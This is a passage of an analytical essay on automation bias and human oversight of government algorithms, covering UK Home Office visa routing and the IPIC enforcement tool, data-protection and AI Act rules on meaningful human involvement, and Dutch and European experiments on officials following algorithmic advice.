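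Officers can distrust a tool and still depend on it. One junior officer told inspectors that staff did not trust CARS, then added, "I just look if it is non-complex". Others used their knowledge of the risk profiles when deciding whether to re-route a case. One said their instinct was to refer an application upwards if it matched, say, three of the indicators. These officers might override the label while following the same profiles that had helped produce it.

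In 81% of the files, inspectors were completely satisfied that there was no evidence of routing influencing the decision. In the other 19%, officers had written that they had taken the routing outcome into account. Staff said this was standard wording that managers expected them to use, and that it only recorded whether the case was complex. The Home Office defended it as an audit trail showing that an officer of the correct grade had assessed the application. Neal thought the wording conflicted with the department's own guidance on confirmation bias.

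An audit trail needs to record the route and the officer's grade, but not that the officer took the route into account. The wording was therefore a mistake, but it hardly proves bias. Officers told to use a standard sentence will use it whether or not the routing influenced them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The 81% figure has a similar weakness, because an officer influenced by the routing could leave it out of the notes, like the benefits caseworker with the red rating.

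The explanation also does not account for the four fifths of files that lacked a sentence managers supposedly expected. The files came from around the world, while inspectors spoke to decision makers in two British centres, so differences in local practice may be the reason. Neal does not break the files down by centre. His sample therefore cannot show that routing influenced 19% of decisions, or that it left 81% unaffected.

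The Home Office could have used the routing criteria to test the claim that routing does not affect decisions, which would have been a better test than asking the officers. Two otherwise similar applicants might plan to spend 9.9% and 10.1% of their incomes on a trip, and that small difference could send one to the non-complex stream and the other to the complex stream. If applicants just above the threshold were refused much more often than those just below it, the routing would probably be affecting outcomes. The comparison could not isolate confirmation bias, because the streams differ in the grade of officer as well as the label.

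### Targets, errors and re-routed cases

Junior officers had a target of 40 to 50 applications a day and senior officers a target of 25. Over a seven-hour day, that allows roughly eight to ten minutes for a non-complex case and 17 for a complex one. Officers said the targets were achievable on some days, particularly when they had family or group applications, but some struggled to meet them. Managers told inspectors that quality mattered more than quantity, but staff said their monthly conversations with managers focused on quantity.

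A re-routed case did not count towards a junior officer's target. An officer who spent eight minutes finding a reason for concern therefore got no credit for the work, but would have got credit for missing the problem and granting the visa. As with the Streaming Tool, this gave officers an incentive to accept the label. Junior officers in Liverpool also did not learn whether the senior officer had agreed that a re-routed case was complex.

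Junior officers re-routed many cases anyway. Of the 6,280 applications from 1 November 2022 with usable data, 3,091 were recorded as non-complex and 529 as re-routed. This means junior officers passed about one in seven of the cases that began as non-complex to more senior officers. This is better evidence than the interviews that they did not simply accept the routing, because re-routing cases went against their own targets. However, it does not show that they re-routed the right cases.

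This caution meant longer waits for applicants. Only 30% of re-routed cases were decided within 15 working days, compared with 50% of complex cases and 92% of non-complex ones.

Inspectors judged that CARS had initially sent 99 of the 100 sampled applications to the correct stream, although they thought officers should later have re-routed three of them. Officers, however, had complained of increasing routing errors. The inspectors may have had a better view of the overall rate, while officers remembered the errors they had to fix. But assistants did work quickly, with targets of 50 applications a day in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon, and one admitted looking only for "trigger words". Correct routing meant only that an application met the Home Office's criteria, so the result does not show whether those criteria identified the applicants most likely to break the rules.

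Some staff had also built their own substitutes for the tool. Staff at one centre kept a shared digital notebook of warning signs, which inspectors regarded as unofficial risk profiles. One centre required officers to refer every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, although national policy did not. A review of CARS alone would miss these influences on an officer's judgement.

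### Feedback from granted visas only

The Home Office had "harm" teams that studied what happened after officers granted visas. They looked at people who came to the UK and then claimed asylum, applied to stay longer or broke their visa conditions. The teams checked whether the original decision had been correct and passed on patterns that could improve CARS. In one case, border staff turned away a person with a visit visa, and the harm team found several other fraudulent applications with similar features.

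The teams could tell an officer about grants that had gone badly but not about wrongful refusals, because someone who never travels cannot show that they would have left on time. An officer who responded to this feedback by refusing more borderline cases would appear to improve, even if most of the additional refusals were mistakes.

Repeat applications could have provided some of the missing evidence. If an applicant had been refused within the previous two years, a manager had to approve the new decision and could have checked whether the first officer had overlooked something. Neal does not describe any systematic checks of this kind.

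The one-sided feedback also affected which applicants CARS singled out. The Home Office based its list of nationalities on asylum claims and on refusals for reasons such as false documents. These criteria are narrower than the old list of adverse events because they exclude officers' general doubts about an applicant. In one week, Croydon's checking team found 80 to 100 forgeries among the applications routed to it. These detections are useful, but staff find more forgeries where they check more documents, so the Streaming Tool's feedback loop could continue in a weaker form.

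### Routing and assurance since 2023

The Home Office (2023) accepted all five of Neal's recommendations and said it had already implemented four, including better first-line assurance. It made CARS permanent and issued a revised assurance framework in March 2023. Its published response gives no review rates and does not address the standard wording in officers' notes.

Bolt, by then chief inspector again, led an inspection of overstaying between March and October 2025. Tuckett (2026), who succeeded him, published the findings in *An inspection of overstayers*. Managers had told Neal that they wanted to be "bolder with the tool", and they seem to have done so. CARS routed 21% of the 4.2 million visit applications received between January 2024 and June 2025 as complex, whereas 42% remained in the complex stream from the start on the single day in Neal's data. The Home Office now had more than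 200 risk profiles for visit visas.

Daily benchmarks for visit visas varied by country group, from 35 to 80 decisions for non-complex cases and from 22 to 35 for complex ones. At 80 a day, an officer has just over five minutes per application. Inspectors agreed that CARS made the work more efficient but noted that routing affected how much scrutiny an application received.

The minimum level of routine checking had fallen. Reviewers now checked at least 25% of a fully trained officer's non-complex decisions and 50% of complex ones, but only from one day each month. With 20 working days in a month, that is about 1.25% of all non-complex decisions and 2.5% of all complex ones, compared with 10% under the earlier rule. The total was higher than these minimums because all decisions by new officers and in some categories of application were still checked, and a separate team sampled decisions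 in response to recent trends. *Visas* (Tapp, 2026), a ministerial answer to Parliament in May 2026, also listed managers' checks, random sampling and audits among the safeguards.

Tuckett's report contains little evidence about wrongful refusals because inspectors sampled 100 people who had received visas and later overstayed, which was sensible for an inspection of overstaying. Five of the files recorded a quality check, and in two of those a manager had overturned an officer's original refusal. The later overstay does not prove that the manager was wrong on the evidence available at the time, but it does identify the decision as a possible mistake. The sample could not include any case in which a manager had wrongly upheld a refusal.

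The inspectors recommended a review of whether daily benchmarks were compromising quality. They also wanted immigration enforcement staff to report every confirmed overstayer to the visa teams, so that officers could learn from those decisions. This would give officers more feedback on the visas they grant but none on wrongful refusals.

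## The IPIC immigration enforcement tool and the legal tests for human oversight

Unlike the visa tools, which sorted people who wanted to enter the UK, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) deals with people already in the country who may have no right to stay. The Home Office began piloting the program in 2016 and uses it to recommend what enforcement staff should do next. Most of what is publicly known about IPIC comes from redacted training manuals and other documents that campaigners and lawyers obtained under freedom of information law. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a formal complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, describes these documents in detail. Privacy International is a London charity that campaigns on surveillance and data, so the complaint is an advocate's reading of them.

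### From recommendation to action

IPIC applies "business rules", not machine learning, to data such as a person's nationality, immigration history, criminal record and health markers. Each rule is a fixed condition that includes or excludes a case. IPIC then lists the matching cases in order of priority, each with a recommended action.

The manuals cover at least six types of work. Some recommendations are fairly minor, such as that someone on immigration bail should report to the Home Office digitally. Others concern preparing a person for removal from the UK, tracing someone who has absconded, or passing details to another public body. The Home Office told inspectors that the uses include "detention on reporting", which means detaining people when they attend a routine appointment. The Home Office has redacted the exact recommendations for several types of work.

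A manager first sets up a group of caseworkers to handle one type of action. For some types, staff can filter the list by age or nationality, for example to find people for a charter flight to a particular country. A caseworker then opens a recommendation and sees tabs on the person's documents, family, vulnerability, barriers to removal and the harm they are thought to pose. The caseworker can accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

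The instructions for this review vary. The manual for removals tells caseworkers to consult the Home Office's main case databases before deciding whether the recommendation is appropriate. The manual for people refused under the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens already living in the UK stay after Brexit, tells staff to consult those databases before changing a decision. According to Privacy International, it gives no such instruction for making the initial decision.

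### The difference between accepting and rejecting

A caseworker who rejects a recommendation must choose a reason from a drop-down menu and can add an explanation in a text box. The caseworker must also update other Home Office systems so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again. Putting a case on hold also requires a reason, but accepting the recommendation, the only other option, does not.

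This may affect the decision itself. A caseworker who is unsure about a removal case can accept the recommendation without explanation or look for a reason that justifies rejecting it. Privacy International's earlier *Automating the hostile environment* asks what would stop officials under pressure from rubber-stamping recommendations when accepting them is so much easier. Visa officers had a similar incentive, because they had to find a manager before granting a red-rated application.

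However, the difference in effort may be smaller than it looks. Choosing from a menu takes seconds, and accepting a recommendation can also create work. For example, staff who accept a recommendation for digital reporting still have to set the person up on the system. The total effort depends on whether the same caseworker carries out the action and whether managers count it towards a target, but the published documents don't make either clear.

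The second effect is on the records. The manuals say that reasons for rejection help to identify "issues in the business rules and/or data". This is sensible, but those reasons reveal only the faults that caseworkers noticed. If a rule wrongly selects people with a pending asylum claim and a caseworker misses the claim, the system records an acceptance with no explanation. An auditor could not tell from that record whether the caseworker had spent twenty minutes reading the file or accepted without reading it. The visa checks that covered only departures from the rating had the same weakness.

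Auditors could still re-read the case. But IPIC keeps the recommendation for at least five years and deletes the other personal data, so they would have to use other databases to reconstruct what the caseworker could have known at the time. Requiring caseworkers to give a reason for accepting a recommendation would help only if the reason were specific. The "Streamed Green" template in Croydon showed how easily staff can meet such a requirement with standard wording.

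For removals and several other types of work, caseworkers also have longer to change a rejection (20 days) than an acceptance (five days). In failed EU Settlement Scheme cases, both kinds of decision take effect when the next weekly batch arrives. Privacy International treats the longer window as another nudge towards accepting, but an unsure caseworker might prefer to reject because a rejection is easier to undo. The clearer problem is that caseworkers have little time to correct a wrong acceptance, which could lead to someone's detention or removal.

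### The complaint and the Home Office's position

Privacy International's complaint, filed on 18 August 2025, argued that these "design nudges", together with thin guidance, encouraged caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions might in practice be fully automated. It also objected to the secrecy, the amount of sensitive data involved and filtering by nationality. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* asks the regulator to order the Home Office to stop processing data with the tools, or at least to make the processing lawful.

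The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office used in reviews of people wearing GPS ankle tags. The tool generated a "harm score" that set the minimum time before a person could move from an ankle tag to a handheld tracker, and it recommended whether to make that change. The Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews between May and August 2023, and said it then dropped the tool because there was too little evidence that it saved work. Privacy International disputes this, citing a Home Office letter from May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation.

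The Home Office had set out its position on IPIC in an earlier freedom of information dispute. *Decision notice* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, quotes the department as saying that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one, and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". The department added that staff were encouraged to reject inappropriate recommendations. Accepting a recommendation did not put it into effect, because staff still had to enter the action on the main casework system.

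These points answer part of the complaint. The extra step gives staff another chance to catch a mistake, and a target for acceptances would have been a serious problem. But an office without a target for acceptances can still have a demanding one for completed cases, which would favour whichever decision is quicker. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets" but gives no figures for IPIC teams.

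The ICO accepted the Home Office's account and found that IPIC was "not an automated decision-making tool". It was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, and noted that the complainant's points about data protection law were not directly relevant to that question. It did not assess how carefully caseworkers reviewed recommendations, so the finding gives the Home Office little help on the issue now in dispute.

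### What data would settle the dispute

The simplest useful figure would be the number of recommendations that staff accepted and rejected for each type of work. The Home Office can probably produce it, because managers can download reports on all IPIC activity over a week, a month or six months. A very low acceptance rate would be strong evidence against the claim that staff rubber-stamp recommendations, but a very high rate would be ambiguous, like the grant rate for green-rated visas in Croydon.

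To tell good rules from careless checking, the Home Office would need a second team of experienced staff to do a blind review of a random sample of both accepted and rejected cases. In a hypothetical example, caseworkers accept 9,000 of 10,000 recommendations and reject 1,000. The second team re-reads 300 from each group. It finds that 15 of the accepted recommendations were inappropriate and that 240 of the rejected ones were. Scaled up, that gives 450 wrong recommendations accepted and 800 rejected, so the over-reliance rate is

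$$\frac{450}{450 + 800} = 36\%$$

If the team had found three inappropriate acceptances instead of 15, the rate would have been about 10%, even though the acceptance rate is 90% in both cases. The estimates would be rough because they depend on a handful of files, but they would be much more informative than the department's assurance that staff decide.

The sample would not show whether the form's design caused the errors. To test this, the Home Office could require caseworkers in some randomly chosen teams to give a short reason for accepting a recommendation, then compare their decisions with those of the other teams. Data on how long caseworkers spent on each recommendation would also help, particularly if many acceptances took only a few seconds.

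The Home Office does not appear to have published any of these figures. It told Privacy International that it checks all data and business rules once a year using a random sample, but it has not published the results. As described, this check covers the tool and its data, so it could find that a rule is selecting the wrong people without showing whether caseworkers noticed. The manual for digital reporting describes an "assurance" tab, but the reports staff can download from it give the number of people placed on digital reporting.

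### The regulator's inquiry in late 2026

After the complaint, Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was investigating, but quoted no statement from the regulator. More than a year later, the ICO appears not to have published a decision on IPIC. In late 2026 an ICO spokesperson said only that it was "actively engaging with the Home Office on matters relating to immigration activities", as quoted in Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*. Those matters could include the complaint, but the statement does not mention it.

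The reprimand was for a different system, Helios, which border officers use to search watchlists. The Home Office launched it in October 2024 without an effective way for officers to report wrong records. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, the department introduced a temporary reporting form a year later. By March 2026, staff had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents, and about 5,000 incorrect records had been removed. A lack of reported errors can therefore mean that reporting them is hard. If caseworkers find it troublesome to reject IPIC's recommendations, the Home Office will also learn less about faults in its rules.

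### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The law has changed since Privacy International complained. Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibited decisions based solely on automated processing that had legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow more of these decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, so the regulator would presumably judge earlier Home Office decisions under the old article.

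Under both versions, much depends on whether the reviewer has a real role in the decision. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment, interprets this as requiring a person who can exercise real influence before the decision is applied and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate does not count as meaningfully involved.

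The ICO gives the example of a hiring manager who sees applicants rated red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications properly and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person submitted them. It considers each decision separately, so one recruitment round can contain both meaningful and token reviews.

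This standard requires Home Office caseworkers to consider each recommendation, not merely accept it. The Home Office's manuals are some evidence that it expects this, at least for removals, but the hiring manager in the example had also been told to review every score.

The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about whether accepting an IPIC recommendation is a significant decision. The Home Office describes IPIC as a way to choose which case a caseworker should progress. Privacy International replies that a recommendation to detain someone can lead directly to their detention. The answer may depend on the type of work, since setting up digital reporting and preparing a removal have very different consequences.

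The ICO's test also differs from the over-reliance rate, because it concerns how the person reviewed the case rather than how often they caught the tool's mistakes. The hiring manager fails the test even if every red score was correct, because the manager never considered the applications. A manager who read every file carefully but was still swayed by wrong scores would probably pass. Regulating how cases are reviewed is reasonable, since people have an interest in being heard whatever the result. But an office can satisfy the legal test and still have a serious problem with automation bias.

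The ICO's non-binding advice comes closer to requiring measurement. A 2019 post reproduced by the ICO on a government news site names automation bias as something that could make a supposedly human decision a solely automated one. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises a related recommendation that regular monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

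That would be a useful check, but it starts from the agreement rate. It would flag a careful caseworker using an accurate tool, who might then have little evidence of having assessed the cases because IPIC doesn't collect reasons for acceptances. The check could also miss someone who overrides the tool often but in the wrong cases, like the reviewers in the hypothetical South office.

In its recruitment work, the ICO criticised employers who could not consistently show how they had reduced the risk of managers relying too heavily on scores. This suggests that organisations need evidence, but the ICO did not specify an error rate or a test using scores known to be wrong. An employer might try to satisfy the ICO with training records and a written policy.

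The ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance about automated decisions in March 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the final guidance was due that summer and that a statutory code was not expected to take effect until 2027. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* still described the guidance as forthcoming.

### SCHUFA and Article 22 in the EU

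The EU has kept the original Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how the article applies when one organisation produces a score and another makes the final decision.

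In this case, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because the agency would deny having made a decision and the bank would not know how the score worked.

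The same reasoning, applied to IPIC, would weaken the argument that a recommendation is harmless because a human step follows it. The test would be how strongly that step depended on the recommendation. SCHUFA does not bind British courts because it was decided after Brexit, but they can take it into account.

The judgment gives no threshold for "draws strongly" and no method of measuring it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications, which is evidence of how often the bank's decisions agreed with the score. The court did not require anyone to compare those decisions with ones made without the score.

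### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

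The EU AI Act classes some systems for credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration as high-risk. But a tool like IPIC might fall outside the Act even if an EU country used it. According to the Act's preamble, the definition of AI should not cover systems that automatically carry out operations using rules defined only by people. A caseworker can over-rely on a simple rule as easily as on a neural network, so this exclusion has little to do with the risk of automation bias.

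A law amending the Act, which entered into force in July 2026, also delayed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Duties for the listed uses, including migration and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into already-regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what a duty to enable awareness of automation bias can achieve. They point out that this bias depends partly on the system's design and partly on the context in which people use it. The Act places this duty on providers, who may have little control over a caseworker's targets, training or workload. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

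Enforcement would also be difficult. A provider could show that it had put a warning in the manual, but a regulator would struggle to prove that an official had been unaware of the bias when making a particular decision. Officials who know about the bias may still give in to it. The students in Skitka's flight experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it could fail.

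The Act arguably already requires some measurement. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, address them and test the system. If over-reliance is a foreseeable risk, a provider may need to test whether its warnings and interface reduce it. This reading is reasonable, but neither article mentions an over-reliance rate or requires tests with real reviewers under normal working conditions. Technical standards could fill the gap. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards used to demonstrate compliance should refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least make it harder to rely on a warning alone.

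### Whether human oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they had two flaws. First, people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require, because the available evidence suggests that they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies therefore let governments defend a faulty tool by pointing to a human reviewer instead of fixing the tool, and let both the agency and the company that built it blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

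The IPIC dispute fits part of this description. When asked how it made sure people were not wrongly selected, the Home Office said that it checked a yearly sample and that the final decision always rested with the caseworker. It offered no evidence on how well caseworkers caught mistakes. But it is hard to know whether having a reviewer made IPIC easier to adopt. The department might have introduced it anyway, and it has defended the secrecy mainly by arguing that migrants could use the information to evade enforcement.

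The rules also have practical benefits that Green may understate. Even an imperfect reviewer can notice something missing from the tool's data, such as a medical letter that arrived yesterday. Reviewers also do not always defer to a tool's warning, as Croydon's visa officers showed with red-rated applications.

Legal tests also give affected people something to enforce. Without Article 22, the SCHUFA applicant would have had a much weaker claim to an explanation, and Privacy International could not have argued that a caseworker's click was too superficial to count as human oversight. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber, which suggests that regulators are willing to use it against large organisations.

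The new UK rules may reduce one incentive that worries Green, which is to keep a token reviewer just to avoid the rules. An organisation would have less reason to do this if it could lawfully automate the decision with safeguards. It would have to inform people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention. These safeguards could be better for an applicant than a reviewer who never reads the file. They would be harder to apply to IPIC, because people can contest a recommendation only if they know about it, and Privacy International reports that the Home Office has not told those affected how the tool is used.

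Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For IPIC, the pilot was the natural time to collect that evidence, when the Home Office was testing only three sets of business rules. The department evaluated IPIC but has released only a redacted summary and background section from the evaluation.

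## Dutch experiments on following algorithmic advice against other evidence

In the British cases, officials had a rating, route or recommendation for each case, so nobody could tell how they would have decided without it. In an experiment, researchers can vary the advice while keeping the case the same. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) used this approach in the Netherlands to test for both automation bias and selective adherence.

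### The teacher task

Participants had to make a decision about school teachers' employment. They received a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. For instance, a poor prediction might appear alongside signs that the teacher was doing well. The researchers counted how often participants followed the prediction.

The participants were 605 Dutch citizens in study 1, 904 citizens in study 2 and 1,345 civil servants in study 3. In each study, some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Studies 2 and 3 also varied the teacher's ethnic background, to see whether people were more willing to accept a negative prediction about someone from a minority.

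Participants were not significantly more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert in any of the three studies. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no evidence of automation bias.

### No extra deference to algorithms

The studies tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert. Automation bias could be severe even if people overrate experts just as much. If 10% of people follow a bad prediction from an algorithm and 10% follow the same prediction from an expert, the difference is zero. It is also zero if both figures are 90%, although nearly everyone has then made the mistake.

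The actual rates in study 2 were low. Averaged over the two ethnic backgrounds, about 11% of participants followed the algorithm and just under 10% followed the expert. With two groups of size $n_1$ and $n_2$, of whom shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ follow the advice, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

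If the 904 participants were split evenly, the interval runs from about 2.5 percentage points fewer people following the algorithm than the expert to 5.5 points more. A difference of 5.5 points would be substantial, since only one person in ten follows the expert. Study 2 alone therefore makes it unlikely that people defer much more to algorithms than to experts, but it can't rule out a moderate difference.

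The 11% is weak evidence of people's ability to resist wrong advice because the task made resistance easy. The contradictory evidence was part of a short text that participants had to read, as in Skitka's written scenario about engine gauges. In the flight simulator, students had to find the disagreement themselves. We can therefore infer little from these results about a visa officer who sees a green rating and never opens the bank statements.

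Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that it is too early to dismiss automation bias in government, because officials may come to trust algorithms more as they get used to them.

### Advice that matched a stereotype

Study 2 is the main evidence for selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that participants were more likely to follow the prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. They found no significant difference in this tendency between algorithmic and human advice. The table gives the share of participants who followed the prediction, with approximate intervals that again assume groups of equal size.

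| Source of the prediction | Majority-background teacher | Minority-background teacher | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 6.2% | 12.9% | 6.7 (1 to 12) |
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | 1.0 (−5 to 7) |

Almost all of the gap is in the human-expert group. When the teacher came from a minority, the odds of following the advice were about 2.2 times as high if it came from the expert, but only 1.1 times as high if it came from the algorithm. Taken at face value, this means people were selective mainly about advice from a human.

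That reading is also too strong for the data. The gap was 5.7 points larger for the expert than for the algorithm, but the interval runs from about −2 to 14, so chance could easily explain the difference. With the two sources combined, the ethnicity gap is just under 4 points, with an interval from roughly zero to 8. This is at the edge of statistical significance, and the exact result depends on the test and the true group sizes. Study 2 offers modest evidence that people more readily accept unfavourable advice when it is about minority teachers, and very little evidence that is specific to algorithms.

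VU Amsterdam's web page about the research, *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?*, presents the findings much less cautiously. It mentions three experiments and states that the study "finds evidence of selective adherence to algorithms", but it leaves out the civil servants, who showed no such pattern.

The design also cannot separate selective adherence from ordinary prejudice. The researchers varied the source of the prediction and the teacher's background, but every participant saw a prediction. Some people may judge a minority teacher more harshly with or without advice. Their decisions would then match an unfavourable prediction more often for minority teachers, even if they had ignored it. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need a group that saw the same evidence without a prediction.

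### The childcare benefits scandal

Study 3 took place shortly after a scandal that made many Dutch officials think about this subject. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It often made parents repay years of benefits because of small paperwork mistakes, and many families fell deep into debt. To help choose which claims its staff should examine, the authority used a risk model that counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

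Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an example of selective adherence, because officials relied on an algorithm whose flags fitted a stereotype about foreigners. This is plausible, but the scandal is poor evidence for that mechanism. A model that uses nationality will flag more foreign parents for checks, and a rule that punishes small mistakes severely will ruin many of the people checked. Both would cause discriminatory harm even if every official gave each score the same weight.

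### Why the civil servants showed no selective adherence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms, which removed the effect found in study 2. The timing fits, but the participants changed from citizens to civil servants at the same time as the political climate changed, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effects of these changes. Repeating the experiment with citizens after the scandal would have helped. If they too had stopped treating minority teachers differently, the scandal would be the more likely cause.

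Civil servants may differ from the general public. They have more practice applying rules to strangers, and many have had training on equal treatment. If this is the explanation, they would have shown no selective adherence before the scandal either.

They may also have given the answer they thought was right without changing how they work. After months of news about discrimination by the tax authority, a civil servant who read about a minority teacher and an unfavourable prediction might well have guessed the purpose of the survey, and it is easy to be fair in a survey. The scandal would then have affected officials' survey answers, which is less reassuring than a change in how they handle cases.

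Chance is a more plausible explanation for the differing results than study 3's large sample might suggest. If civil servants were as selective as the citizens in study 2, with the same rates averaged over the two sources, a study of 1,345 people, divided evenly, would find a statistically significant gap only about two times in three. If the true gap was half as large, which is quite possible because a borderline positive result often overstates the effect, the study would detect it only about one time in five. The gap in study 2 may also have been a fluke that study 3 correctly failed to reproduce.

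The awareness explanation is reasonable, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it. No direct replication of the teacher experiments appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, so the later evidence comes from studies with different tasks.

### Dutch police officers and escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested 124 Dutch police officers on a task from their own job. The officers completed 294 short scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each one, they chose one of two places to block the offenders' escape, with a recommendation from a mock AI system. Earlier interviews with police had shown which location officers would usually favour. For the cash machine robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because these offenders tend to flee in fast cars.

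The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the location officers would expect, and whether it explained the choice. Officers rated how trustworthy the advice was from 1 to 7. Advice that went against their professional judgement scored 0.38 points lower (95% interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations made no statistically significant difference.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought, rather than trusting AI blindly. They note that officers may therefore correct faulty advice, but that a fair system may also fail to correct a biased officer. On the project's website, ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023) makes the stronger claim that officers trusted the system "only" when it confirmed their earlier judgement. The difference of about a third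 of a point on a seven-point scale shows slightly lower trust in unexpected advice, which does not support that claim.

Lower trust may also be sensible, since an officer who knows from experience that robbers use the motorway has reason to doubt a system that points elsewhere. The belief that might have affected officers' judgement was professional knowledge, which may be right, whereas in the teacher studies it was an ethnic stereotype. The police experiment had no correct location, so we can't tell from it whether officers were rejecting good or bad advice.

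Officers who followed advice they agreed with might have chosen the same location anyway, so this finding does not show that the advice affected their choices. The experiment originally included a group of officers who received no recommendation, which could have shown how much the advice changed choices. Selten and colleagues removed this group from the analysis because it was not relevant to the hypotheses they had registered in advance.

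### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that did include a group without AI. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, about half from human resources and half from banking.

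The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had done as many sums as they could in five minutes and then played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had completed, or how much money that applicant had repaid, so unlike most survey participants, they had a reason to choose well.

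One group of professionals decided alone. A second had help from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality in its predictions. It strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. A third group had a "fair" AI that left out both characteristics. Participants knew which AI they had, and the researchers had warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

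The professionals gave little weight to either system. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two steps, participants chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. The fair AI influenced them no more than the generic one, although the researchers had told them it would keep them from discriminating.

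The AI still had some influence on the overall pattern of decisions. Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, the gender bias reversed, putting women at a disadvantage, and Italians also did worse. A system can therefore shift outcomes for a whole group even if individual reviewers disregard much of its advice.

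Gaudeul and colleagues describe the low uptake as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but they had no group that received the same advice from a human expert. People often give too little weight to advice from anyone, so the professionals may not have objected to the AI in particular. The Dutch teacher studies did make this comparison and found no clear difference.

The study is also the best test of selective adherence among these experiments, because the researchers asked the professionals about their preferences before they made any choices. The researchers conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when it favoured the same type of applicant as they did. But their own analysis suggests that the AI did not strengthen those preferences. The gap between professionals who favoured a type of applicant and those who did not was about the same with the fair AI,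 the generic AI or no AI.

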